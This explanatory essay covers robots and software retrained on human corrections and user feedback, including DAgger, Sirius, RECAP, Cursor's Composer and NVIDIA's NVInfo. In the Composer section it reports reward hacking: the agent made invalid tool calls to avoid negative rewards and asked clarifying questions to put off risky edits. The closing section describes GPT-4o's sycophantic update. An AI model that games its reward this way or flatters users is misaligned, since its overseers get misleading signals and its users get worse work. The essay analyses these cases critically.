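A skilled operator rarely lets a shirt twist, so the demonstrations contain few twisted shirts. If the robot grips a sleeve slightly too low and the shirt twists, its policy has been trained on few examples of that situation. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong too, and may lead to a position even less like those in the demonstrations.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compared two limits on the cost of such errors. Suppose a task takes *T* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. A policy copies an expert and chooses wrongly with probability *ε* in the situations that the demonstrations cover. Each of the *T* steps has a chance *ε* of starting trouble, and the trouble can spoil up to *T* steps, so

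extra cost compared with the expert ≤ *εT*²

Now suppose that the error rate is *ε* in the situations the policy itself reaches, and that one wrong choice adds at most *u* to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ *uεT*

If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, *u* is a small number that doesn't grow with the length of the task. If mistakes are permanent, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the second limit is no better than the first. For an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, the limits are:

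| Training | Limit on extra cost |
|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 0.01 × 100² = 100 |
| Own situations, a mistake costs 1 step | 1 × 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| Own situations, a mistake costs 5 steps | 5 × 0.01 × 100 = 5 |
| Own situations, mistakes are permanent | 100 × 0.01 × 100 = 100 |

The total error over 100 steps cannot exceed 100, so the limit for copying rules nothing out. That limit is also a worst case. A robot that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers would spend about 37 of the 100 steps in trouble on average. The growth is clearer in shorter tasks, where doubling the length from 10 steps to 20 would raise that average from about 0.5 steps to about 2.

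DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the method Ross and colleagues proposed, collects data from the situations the learner reaches. The expert first demonstrates the task. Then the learner acts, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies comes close to the second limit.

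The *ε* in that limit covers a wider range of situations, so it may be higher than the error rate for plain copying. The proof also assumes a mathematically simple (strongly convex) training objective, which modern neural networks don't have, so the limit is a guide for today's robots but isn't guaranteed to hold.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, on a track floating in space. Training a policy on more of a human's laps did not improve it, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. The DAgger policy almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a policy that copied the expert, here a planning program, often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped from further away, so its demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck. As in the cooling experiment by Lazic and colleagues, more records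 of ordinary good operation added little.

### Takeovers as training data

DAgger asks the expert to label actions while the learner is in control. This is awkward for a human driver, who turns the wheel and feels the car respond late or not at all. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that labelling without control is less safe and probably makes the labels worse. In their version the human takes full control when necessary, and it did better than DAgger and plain copying on a simulated and a real driving task. However, the human labels only the situations in which she takes over, while the DAgger proof assumes labels for every situation the learner reaches.

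Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system called Sirius that applies the idea to robot arms:

1. An operator records demonstrations, from which the researchers train a first policy.
2. The robot works while the operator watches. If it goes wrong or is about to, she takes over with a hand controller and then returns control.
3. The software sorts all recorded movements into demonstrations, interventions, the robot's last 15 movements before an intervention, and its other movements.
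4. Training gives interventions half the total weight and ignores the 15 movements before them.
5. The robot starts using the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

Sirius ignores the robot's last 15 movements before an operator takes over, because the operator was presumably responding to something the robot had just done. Those movements last about two seconds, the average reaction time the researchers observed.

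The weight of each movement is the share its class should have in training divided by its share of the recordings. With invented numbers for 10,000 movements:

| Class | Recorded | Share of recordings | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Interventions | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before an intervention | 500 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot movements | 6,500 | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

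Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two physical tasks, including inserting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds, its policies beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the physical robot. A standard copying method did worse when trained on the same recordings, because it also copied the mistakes. Performance also fell when the researchers removed the special weight for any one class, or gave interventions much more or less than half the total weight.

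The physical results are less certain than the simulated ones. Each comes from a single training run and 32 trials, so a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Only one operator supervised each task, so the results also depend on that person's skill and caution.

Liu and colleagues also tested which runs were worth keeping as training data. On a simulated task in which the robot fits a nut onto a peg, they kept only the 500 runs with the most interventions, out of more than 3,000. The resulting policy was at least as good as one trained on all the runs, and training took about half as long. None of the other four selection rules they tried produced a policy that matched the one trained on the full data. Smooth runs, which make up most of the data once the robot works well, contributed comparatively little to training.

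Other researchers combined takeovers with reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries different actions and training favours those that lead to a reward. The best-known example is HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *SOP* (2026), a study from the robot maker AgiBot, says HIL-SERL achieves expert-level performance on complex tasks but trains one robot on one task at a time.

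When a robot learns by trial and error, people can intervene too often. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how well HIL-SERL learned, and that letting the robot explore within safe limits was often more effective than guiding it frequently. In the paper's protocol, the operator completes the first three to five attempts herself. Later she lets the robot keep trying until time runs out, and demonstrates the whole task again only after five failures in a row. The researchers admit that operators can't follow this protocol strictly.

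### Predicting failure and asking for help

Sirius needs an operator who watches all the time, the kind of monitoring Bainbridge thought people do badly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this work with Sirius-Fleet, in which software monitors several robots and escalates to a human (*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, 2024).

Its world model is a learned predictor. Training on video of many robot tasks teaches it to compress each camera image into a short list of numbers and to forecast how those numbers will change. While a robot works, the model generates several possible versions of the next few moments, and two checks examine them:

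- A failure check estimates how closely they resemble the moments before earlier human takeovers.
- A novelty check measures how far they are from the situations the robot usually meets in that task.

If either result crosses a threshold, the system alerts a person, who watches the robot and decides whether to take over. Suppose a robot is about to push a cup off a table. The failure check may flag this if an operator has stopped a similar push before. If nobody has, the novelty check may still flag it because cups are rarely so close to the edge. But both checks could miss a failure that looks ordinary and that no operator has caught before.

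Liu, Zhang and colleagues used 12 simulated and 10 physical tasks. A person had to supervise the whole first round because the failure check learns from human takeovers. The researchers report an average success rate of over 95% for the robots with human help, not for the policy alone.

Later systems have automated more of the interventions. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five physical tasks, and an 8.6% improvement in average success. At least on these tasks, many of the human takeovers were unnecessary for good results.

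### RECAP: corrections, practice and a judge of progress

A robot that copies people can at best work about as well as they do. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, therefore combined demonstrations and corrections with reinforcement learning in a method called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it in *π∗0.6* to train a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

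The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many kinds of robots. For each new task, the researchers trained it further on demonstrations of that task and then repeated these steps one or more times:

1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert who can take over. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. The researchers train a second network, the value function, on all the data so far. It looks at the camera images and estimates how many steps remain until success. For attempts that end in failure, it learns to give a very poor score.
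3. The value function marks each movement as positive or negative, depending on how much progress followed.
4. The policy trains on all the movements, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot later works, it always receives the positive mark, so it produces the kind of movement that led to progress.

For step 3, RECAP compares the estimates before and after a stretch of 50 steps:

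advantage = steps left before − steps left after − 50

Suppose the value function estimates that 400 steps remain in folding a shirt. If it estimates 50 steps later that 330 remain, the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations, and the advantage is +20. If the shirt slips and the new estimate is 420, the advantage is −70. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the new data counted as positive. They also counted every human correction as positive, whatever the value function estimated.

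The value function helps locate mistakes within an attempt. A failed attempt at making coffee may contain several minutes of good work and one bad movement. A sudden drop in the function's estimate shows roughly where the attempt went wrong, whereas a label for the whole attempt shows only that something did.

Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful tasks per hour, and compared the final models with ones that had not yet learned from their own attempts:

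| Task | New data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts | Throughput up by 50% |
| Varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | 450 autonomous attempts, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | 414 autonomous attempts, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
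| Box assembly | Two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, after falling in the first round |

Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. The failure rates are better evidence of reliability than throughput, which also rises if the robot works faster. In the second round on T-shirts and shorts, for instance, most of the throughput gain came from speed.

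### What more robots add

RECAP collects a batch of data, retrains the model and redeploys it. *SOP* describes a system that makes this cycle much shorter. Several robots send each finished attempt, including any human takeover, to a shared cloud server, which trains the policy continuously and returns an updated version, typically within seconds or tens of seconds. Each robot switches to the new policy only between attempts, so that its behaviour doesn't change partway through a task.

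AgiBot ran ten two-armed robots for three hours. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes, and all ten shared one policy. With HG-DAgger as the training method, success rates reached 94% for restocking, 96% for folding and 98% for box assembly.

For groceries alone, AgiBot also measured how quickly fleets of different sizes first reached an 80% success rate. The last column multiplies that time by the number of robots:

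| Robots | Success after 180 minutes | Minutes to reach 80% | Total robot-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 287 |

Four robots learned 2.4 times as fast as one, so they used 65% more robot time in total. *SOP* calls this near-linear scaling, but if they had learned four times as fast, they would have needed only 43 minutes. A company in a hurry may still want the larger fleet, which also had the highest success rate after three hours. But if each robot needs its own operator, the human work increases along with the robot time.

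Labelling and correcting a robot's attempts can take considerable work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 robots, includes a single-robot method for comparison. In that method, operators labelled the robot's attempts as successes or failures and sometimes intervened in difficult parts of the task for five to ten attempts in a row. For assembling a stool, the study reports an intervention fraction of 80% over 100 attempts.

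### Separating corrections from practice

In most of these experiments, the robot gets human corrections, more practice and success labels all at once, so it is hard to tell how much the corrections contributed.

The clearest evidence that practice can improve a robot without takeovers comes from the RECAP experiments with T-shirts and shorts. The robot received no corrections on this task, but its throughput rose by half. People still had to label the outcomes. Amin and colleagues explain that corrections had become difficult because the robot was approaching the expert's speed.

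A second RECAP experiment seems to offer similar evidence, but the paper describes its data inconsistently. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, the robot learned this without any intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. Until this inconsistency is resolved, the result can't show what practice achieves alone.

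For the espresso, box and varied laundry tasks, the robot had data from both corrections and its own practice, and Amin and colleagues don't report training the same model without the corrections. They argue that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it would not have tried. Takeovers disrupt the work, vary in quality and do little to improve subtler things such as speed, which the researchers left to practice. It is plausible that corrections and practice help in these different ways, but the experiments don't measure their separate effects.

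The training method also matters. For the task with T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues applied two established reinforcement-learning methods to the same data as RECAP, and both struggled to improve on the starting model. So in the trust-usage-data loop, data may not make a robot more reliable, even when the same data are good enough for another method.

*SOP* compares learning on the job with training on more demonstrations. For a model trained on half the available demonstrations, 80 more hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of work with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Even if four robots worked for all three hours, that is only 12 robot-hours. This strongly supports DAgger's central idea that a robot learns most from situations it reaches itself. But the three hours included both corrections and the robot's own attempts, so the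 comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

There is some evidence that corrections matter more when the task varies a lot. AgiBot tried its system with HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, and with RECAP, which relies on a value function. HG-DAgger outperformed RECAP by the widest margin in grocery restocking, where the robot handles many different products. *SOP* suggests that it is hard to estimate progress with a value function across so much variety, while a correction shows the robot directly what to do.

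Corrections are also less dependable than these methods assume. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people experienced in steering robots supervise three simulated tasks, and compared each human action with the one the robot would have taken. The human action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. People tended to step in when the robot stalled, and their takeovers were less efficient than their own demonstrations. Taking over an arm mid-movement may be harder than starting from the beginning.

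This is a problem for RECAP, which marks every correction as positive, and for Sirius, which gives corrections half the weight in training. Both still produced better robots, so either the corrections must have been good enough overall or the other data made up for the bad ones. The participants in *Q-OIL* worked in a simulator, and expert operators on physical robots may do better. *Q-OIL* recommends treating corrections as soft guidance.

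A direct test would train three copies of a policy from the same starting point. One would learn from autonomous attempts with success labels, another from the same number of attempts with corrections, and the third from demonstrations that took operators as long to record as the corrections took to make. The test should count the operators' hours because a correction that helps more than an autonomous attempt may also take far more of their time.

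### When interventions become rare

As a robot improves, people take over less often. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues saw the share of movements made by people fall from round to round on all four tasks. *ARMADA* (2025), which describes a system that detects failures and calls for help, reports that human intervention dropped by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. ARMADA started with more human intervention, so a larger drop was possible.

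The remaining corrections mostly concern unusual failures. Suppose a robot takes five minutes to fold a shirt and drops one in every 500. It would drop one about every 42 hours of work. A fleet of 96 would drop one about every 26 minutes, so there is good reason to share data between robots. But no operator can watch 96 robots at once, so learning from rare failures depends on an automatic alert that detects them.

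Rare corrections can also have too much influence on training. In the Sirius example above, interventions made up 10% of the recordings, so each movement in them had a weight of 5 to bring their share to half the total weight. If interventions made up only 0.5%, each movement would need a weight of 100, and a single clumsy takeover could noticeably change the policy.

The lack of an intervention is even harder to interpret, because a log of takeovers doesn't show the reason for it. The robot may have done well, or it may have made a mistake that nobody noticed, as in the shop's falling count of corrections. The operator may also have seen a mistake and waited to find out whether the robot could recover, as operators are supposed to do under the protocol that lets a robot try until time runs out.

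Sirius treats movements without a takeover as normal behaviour and trains on them, so unnoticed mistakes become examples to copy. Sirius-Fleet has a further weakness because it measures the policy's performance by the share of human intervention, and makes its novelty check less sensitive as that share falls. This saves work if the robot has improved, but if the operator has merely become less attentive, the system will request help from her less often just when she is missing more. Liu, Zhang and colleagues intended the adjustment for robots that are improving, and it works only if people keep intervening at the same standard.

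Labelling the outcome of each attempt, as in RECAP, resolves part of this ambiguity, because a dropped shirt then counts as a failure even if nobody took over. Software companies such as Cursor can collect signals from what users do next, but a person or a sensor has to check the robot's work. A tired person can still mislabel a shirt, but checking a finished one takes less attention than watching every movement. Random checks, as in the shop example, would also show how often attempts without an intervention succeeded.

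### From a practised task to an unfamiliar home

Almost all the success rates in these studies come from tasks that the robots had practised. AgiBot's grocery test used 40 products from more than 500 that the model had already handled in its original training. About 70% of the 40 typically came up again during the three hours of learning on the job. A success rate of 94% is therefore weak evidence of how well the robot would handle a product it has never seen. *ARMADA* collects data on folding towels in three scenes and tests the policy in a fourth, but the task stays the same.

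Amin and colleagues offer some evidence from less controlled settings. Their robots made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs show that the robots can keep working beyond a short test, but they do not measure the success rate across many homes with different tables, lighting, clothes and people.

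Learning one task also may not help with another. Amin and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each task, so practice with espresso did not improve the laundry robot. AgiBot's shared policy avoided this problem on its three kinds of task, but its final success rate depended heavily on how much the model had learned beforehand. *SOP* also leaves open whether a fleet can keep adding skills without losing old ones.

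People also reset the scene between attempts. The success rates don't reflect this work, and AgiBot left the time it took out of its throughput figures. In a home, the resident would have to pick up the shirt or put the cup back.

A more serious limit is that DAgger's better mathematical guarantee holds only if an expert can recover from the robot's mistakes. An operator can straighten a twisted shirt and the robot can learn from the correction, but taking over can't undo a broken glass or an injured hand. To guard against mistakes like these, a robot in a home would need enforced limits on its speed and force, much like the permissions that keep a coding agent away from live data.

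## Cursor and NVIDIA's NVInfo: software retrained on its users' behaviour

Users of the code editor Cursor can supply training data just by keeping or deleting what its AI models write. Unlike an operator who takes over a robot arm, they may not realise that they are correcting anything. Cursor turns their reactions into rewards and has retrained its models on them several times a day. The chip maker NVIDIA retrained parts of NVInfo, an agent that answers its employees' questions, with the help of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a much smaller set of data than Cursor's.

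Both companies describe how they turned their users' behaviour into data and trained a new model on it. Few of the other cases include such an account. Neither company has published good evidence that its product as a whole makes fewer mistakes as a result.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, the company announced (Cursor, 2026). SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

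### Tab: a reward for every suggestion

Tab is Cursor's autocomplete feature. Whenever a developer types a character or moves her cursor, a model predicts her next edit, and she can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports more than 400 million requests a day. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, which robotics researchers also use.)

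An unwanted suggestion is a distraction, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The average reward is positive only if *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so in the second case the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

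The training calculation works only on suggestions from the model being trained, so after each update Cursor has to give the new version to users and collect fresh reactions. This took 1.5 to 2 hours per round in September 2025. Jain describes no tests before each release.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly moved, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The table assumes an old accept rate of 30%, which is an invented figure:

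| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accept rate | 30% | 38.4% |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

On these numbers, developers get as many useful suggestions as before and 30% fewer unwanted ones. That is a benefit, but the accepted code may be no better, since holding back doubtful suggestions would be enough to produce this result.

The accept rate can also be a misleading target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub first optimised its assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, and later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves only one keystroke. GitHub now also optimises for the number of characters that users accept and keep.

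### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is the model behind Cursor's own coding agent. Cursor trained it mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained in March 2026 why the company added training on real use: a computer that runs the agent's commands is much easier to simulate than the person who directs it. Each cycle has five steps:

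1. Cursor gives the current version to users and records how they respond.
2. Its software converts billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model to earn more reward.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

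The whole cycle takes about five hours. Developers decide whether to keep an edit, but Cursor sets the reward for that choice and decides which version they get next. Jackson and colleagues do not list all the user actions that count.

They do report an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, for Composer 1.5:

| Metric | Change | What it measures | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
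| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% | Whether users keep the code | Unnoticed bugs persist, and good code goes when plans change |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | Complaints to the agent | Some users fix the code themselves or give up |
| Latency | −10.3% | Waiting time | A fast answer can be wrong |

Jackson and colleagues give no group sizes or margins of error, but chance is probably not the main worry because so many people used Cursor. If 80% of edits persisted before and the 2.28% is a relative increase, about 7,700 independent edits in each group would usually be enough to detect it.

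A bigger problem is that the first two metrics resemble the model's training objective. If the model is rewarded for edits that persist, a rise in persistence shows that the training worked as intended, but the code may still contain as many bugs as before.

### When avoiding the work earned more reward

Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. Jackson and colleagues found two cases of this in Composer's training on real users.

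The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example earns 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 for an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also earns −1, a genuine attempt is again the better choice.

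The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and code it never wrote could not earn a bad score. Composer therefore learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function had no point at which asking became worse than editing. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but have not published the new formula.

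Tab's simplified reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. That suits autocomplete, because the developer hasn't asked for anything and loses little if no suggestion appears. But when she asks an agent to do a job, a reward of 0 for not doing it lets the model avoid a negative reward by doing nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users, who are trying to get things done, than in a simulation. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. In both of their examples, the reward did not capture what users wanted. Staff discovered the second problem because they were tracking how often the agent edited code, which they could do only after deciding it mattered. Users can't react to a bug they haven't noticed, so a reward based on their reactions misses it, as does the shop's count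 of reported corrections.

Training without users has similar problems. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes artificial tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, it used a leftover cache file to work out part of the deleted code. Cursor also found that one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the reward for a whole task. It now inserts a short hint where the mistake happened, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act without the hint as it would with it. Like the value function in RECAP, this helps locate the bad step in a long attempt during training.

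User data has also gone into later models. Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, jointly trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor. So much else changed between models that nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from user data.

### How NVIDIA's staff traced complaints to their causes

NVInfo has far fewer users than Cursor. It serves more than 30,000 employees, but only about 800 use it each week, asking roughly 2,000 questions. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how it answers them. A model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialised "experts", such as the one for company policies. Another model rewrites the question as search queries. NVInfo then retrieves documents, ranks them and writes an answer with links to its sources.

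Employees can rate an NVInfo answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a reason. This is explicit feedback, whereas Cursor relies largely on implicit feedback, inferred from what users do. In three months, NVIDIA collected 1,224 ratings, 729 positive and 495 negative. If the weekly volume held steady, employees asked about 26,000 questions in that time and rated one in 21. About 40% of the ratings were negative, but the share of bad answers could be different because the employees who rate answers may not be typical.

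A thumbs-down doesn't identify the step that failed. To find routing errors, staff had a language model judge whether questions had gone to the right expert. It flagged 140 as misrouted, but only 32 were. Staff traced 26 of the 495 negative ratings to routing errors. For example, the router had sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the expert on public holidays, when the answer was in the company's policies.

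Shukla and colleagues write that the language model detected routing errors with 77% accuracy. By their own counts, however, 23% of its flags were correct and 77% were false alarms, so the accuracy figure may be a mistake. Either way, someone who knew the company had to check the model's flags.

For query rewriting, staff read 250 of the negative cases and found ten errors. In one, the model expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team", although RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services. Shukla and colleagues report an error rate of 3.2%, or about 16 of all 495 cases, but ten in 250 is 4%. They do not explain the difference.

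Staff used the ratings to decide where to look, and specialists then contributed the facts needed for a repair. Shukla and colleagues found the manual reading too slow to continue at a larger scale.

### What the smaller models gained

To retrain the router, NVIDIA combined 729 original examples with the 32 corrections. After removing duplicates, it used 60% of the remaining 685 for training and 40% for testing. For query rewriting, it had only ten errors to work with. Staff chose four, corrected them and gave them as examples to a large language model, which generated about 5,000 artificial examples. NVIDIA kept 10% of the artificial examples for the final test.

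It then fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters for each job, to replace one with 70 billion:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 96% | 96% | 0.26 s | 0.08 s |
| Query rewriting | 73.8% | 77.5% | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |

The clearest gain is in cost, because a model about one-ninth the size needs much less hardware, although Shukla and colleagues give no dollar figure. The saving depended on fine-tuning, since the small router scored only 14% without it.

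Users would notice less of a difference in speed. The router became 70% faster but accounted for only a small part of the average response time of about 12 seconds. If each step runs once per question, the two changes together cut the response time by about one second, or 8%.

The new router's 96% accuracy could mean that it learned from the corrections or that it merely imitated the old router. The 729 original examples match the number of thumbs-up ratings, so they were probably questions whose answers users liked, labelled with the old router's choice. If so, a perfect copy of the old router would agree with 729 of the 761 labels, or 95.8%. The test set would have contained only about 13 of the 32 corrections, and Shukla and colleagues do not report how many of those the new router got right.

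If this reading is correct, NVIDIA could have achieved most of the saving by training a small model to copy the large one's decisions, without using any complaints from users.

The 3.7-percentage-point gain in query rewriting is weak evidence too. With about 500 test questions, the difference between two independent scores has a margin of error of about 5 points. Both models presumably answered the same questions, which could narrow the margin, but the figures needed to calculate it haven't been published. The test questions also came from the same generator as the training data, so they can't show how the model handles questions employees ask in their own words.

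Of the 495 negative ratings, 453 (91.5%) fell outside the two faults, so even perfect repairs would have removed only 42 complaints. Shukla and colleagues name other possible failures, such as failing to find a document that exists or making up an answer, but do not count them. In one place they call routing and rewriting the two major failure modes, but their numbers better support their conclusion elsewhere that the retrieval, ranking and answer-writing stages need more work.

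### What users' replies can teach a model

Companies can also learn from what people write after an unsatisfactory answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such replies in two large public collections of chatbot conversations. In the 109 conversations they went through turn by turn, feedback made up more than half of the users' later messages. Most of it was negative, such as a rephrased request or a correction.

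Praise was a risky signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the chatbot for answering questions it should have refused. Ratings can also reward flattery, as they did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to users' questions, sometimes with the complaint in view and sometimes from scratch. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions written by people, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores for one of the two collections, WildChat:

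| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the difficult ones. Random questions also worked well, so much of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

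They also tried a simpler method that promotes praised answers and discourages criticised ones, which is closer to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It barely changed Vicuna's score on MT-Bench and lowered its score on WildBench.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be very useful. They asked models to improve a flawed answer with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one.

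They then took the cases where only the version written with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked another language model which version was better. It chose the fixed version in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. Studies that rely on such judges may therefore underrate feedback, including the one by Liu and colleagues, which used automated judges throughout.

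But the reply has weaknesses too. A language model also decided whether each problem was fixed, and in the real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train a model. They showed that a complaint helps to repair the answer it refers to, whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints make a model better at answering other people's questions, so both findings can be true. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that fewer than half of the complaints would apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan has stated a personal preference, and a model trained on that request might give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

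More specific complaints help more. In a test where researchers planted errors in correct answers, the smaller model fixed 49% of them without help. It fixed about 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to correct it. A thumbs-down with no comment is the weakest of these signals, and a deleted edit may be weaker still, because the developer could have deleted it for reasons unrelated to its quality.

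Software also has to detect complaints before it can use them. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had marked by hand, and 39% of what it labelled as feedback was not feedback. Newer models probably do better, but Cursor's count of dissatisfied follow-ups depends on a similar judgement, and Jackson and colleagues do not report its accuracy.

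### Acceptance, cost and reliability

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a 10% discount to the online shop's invoices. The agent's code applies the discount after tax, but the law requires it before tax. She tries one invoice, which looks right, and keeps the code. Cursor's metrics would show that the edit persisted and that she didn't complain. A smaller model that wrote the same code would have been cheaper and perhaps faster, but the invoices would still be wrong.

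Acceptance, cost and reliability can change independently. Tab's accept rate and Composer's two user metrics measure acceptance. Composer's shorter latency and NVInfo's smaller models improve speed and cost. Only NVInfo's two accuracy scores measure correctness directly, and one didn't change while the other comes from artificial questions.

A held-out test, with tasks used in neither training nor the reward, would measure reliability more directly. Cursor already tests each version of Composer before release, so it could publish those scores alongside the A/B results. NVIDIA has about 300 questions with known answers. Before the changes, a language model acting as judge scored NVInfo 4.2 out of 5 for correctness on these questions. Shukla and colleagues don't publish a score from after the changes.

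A randomised comparison would add evidence from real work, which a fixed set of tasks may not represent. Cursor could assign developers to one of three versions of Composer: one frozen, one retrained on users' reactions, and one given the same amount of extra training in simulation. Comparing the two retrained versions would show what the users' data contributed. The outcome should be something that isn't part of the reward, such as how often somebody has to fix a bug in the agent's code within a month.

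NVInfo gets too few questions for this approach if thumbs-down ratings are the outcome. About 1.9% of its questions got a thumbs-down, and perfect repairs to routing and rewriting would lower that to about 1.7%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 115,000 questions in each of two groups, or more than two years at 2,000 questions a week in total. Having people label a few hundred real routing questions, without seeing either router's choice, would test the routing repair much sooner.

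## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when user feedback made a model worse

NVIDIA's staff read thumbs-down ratings to find faults in NVInfo. In April 2025, OpenAI made such ratings part of the reward for training GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with, flattered and validated users even when this did not help them. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

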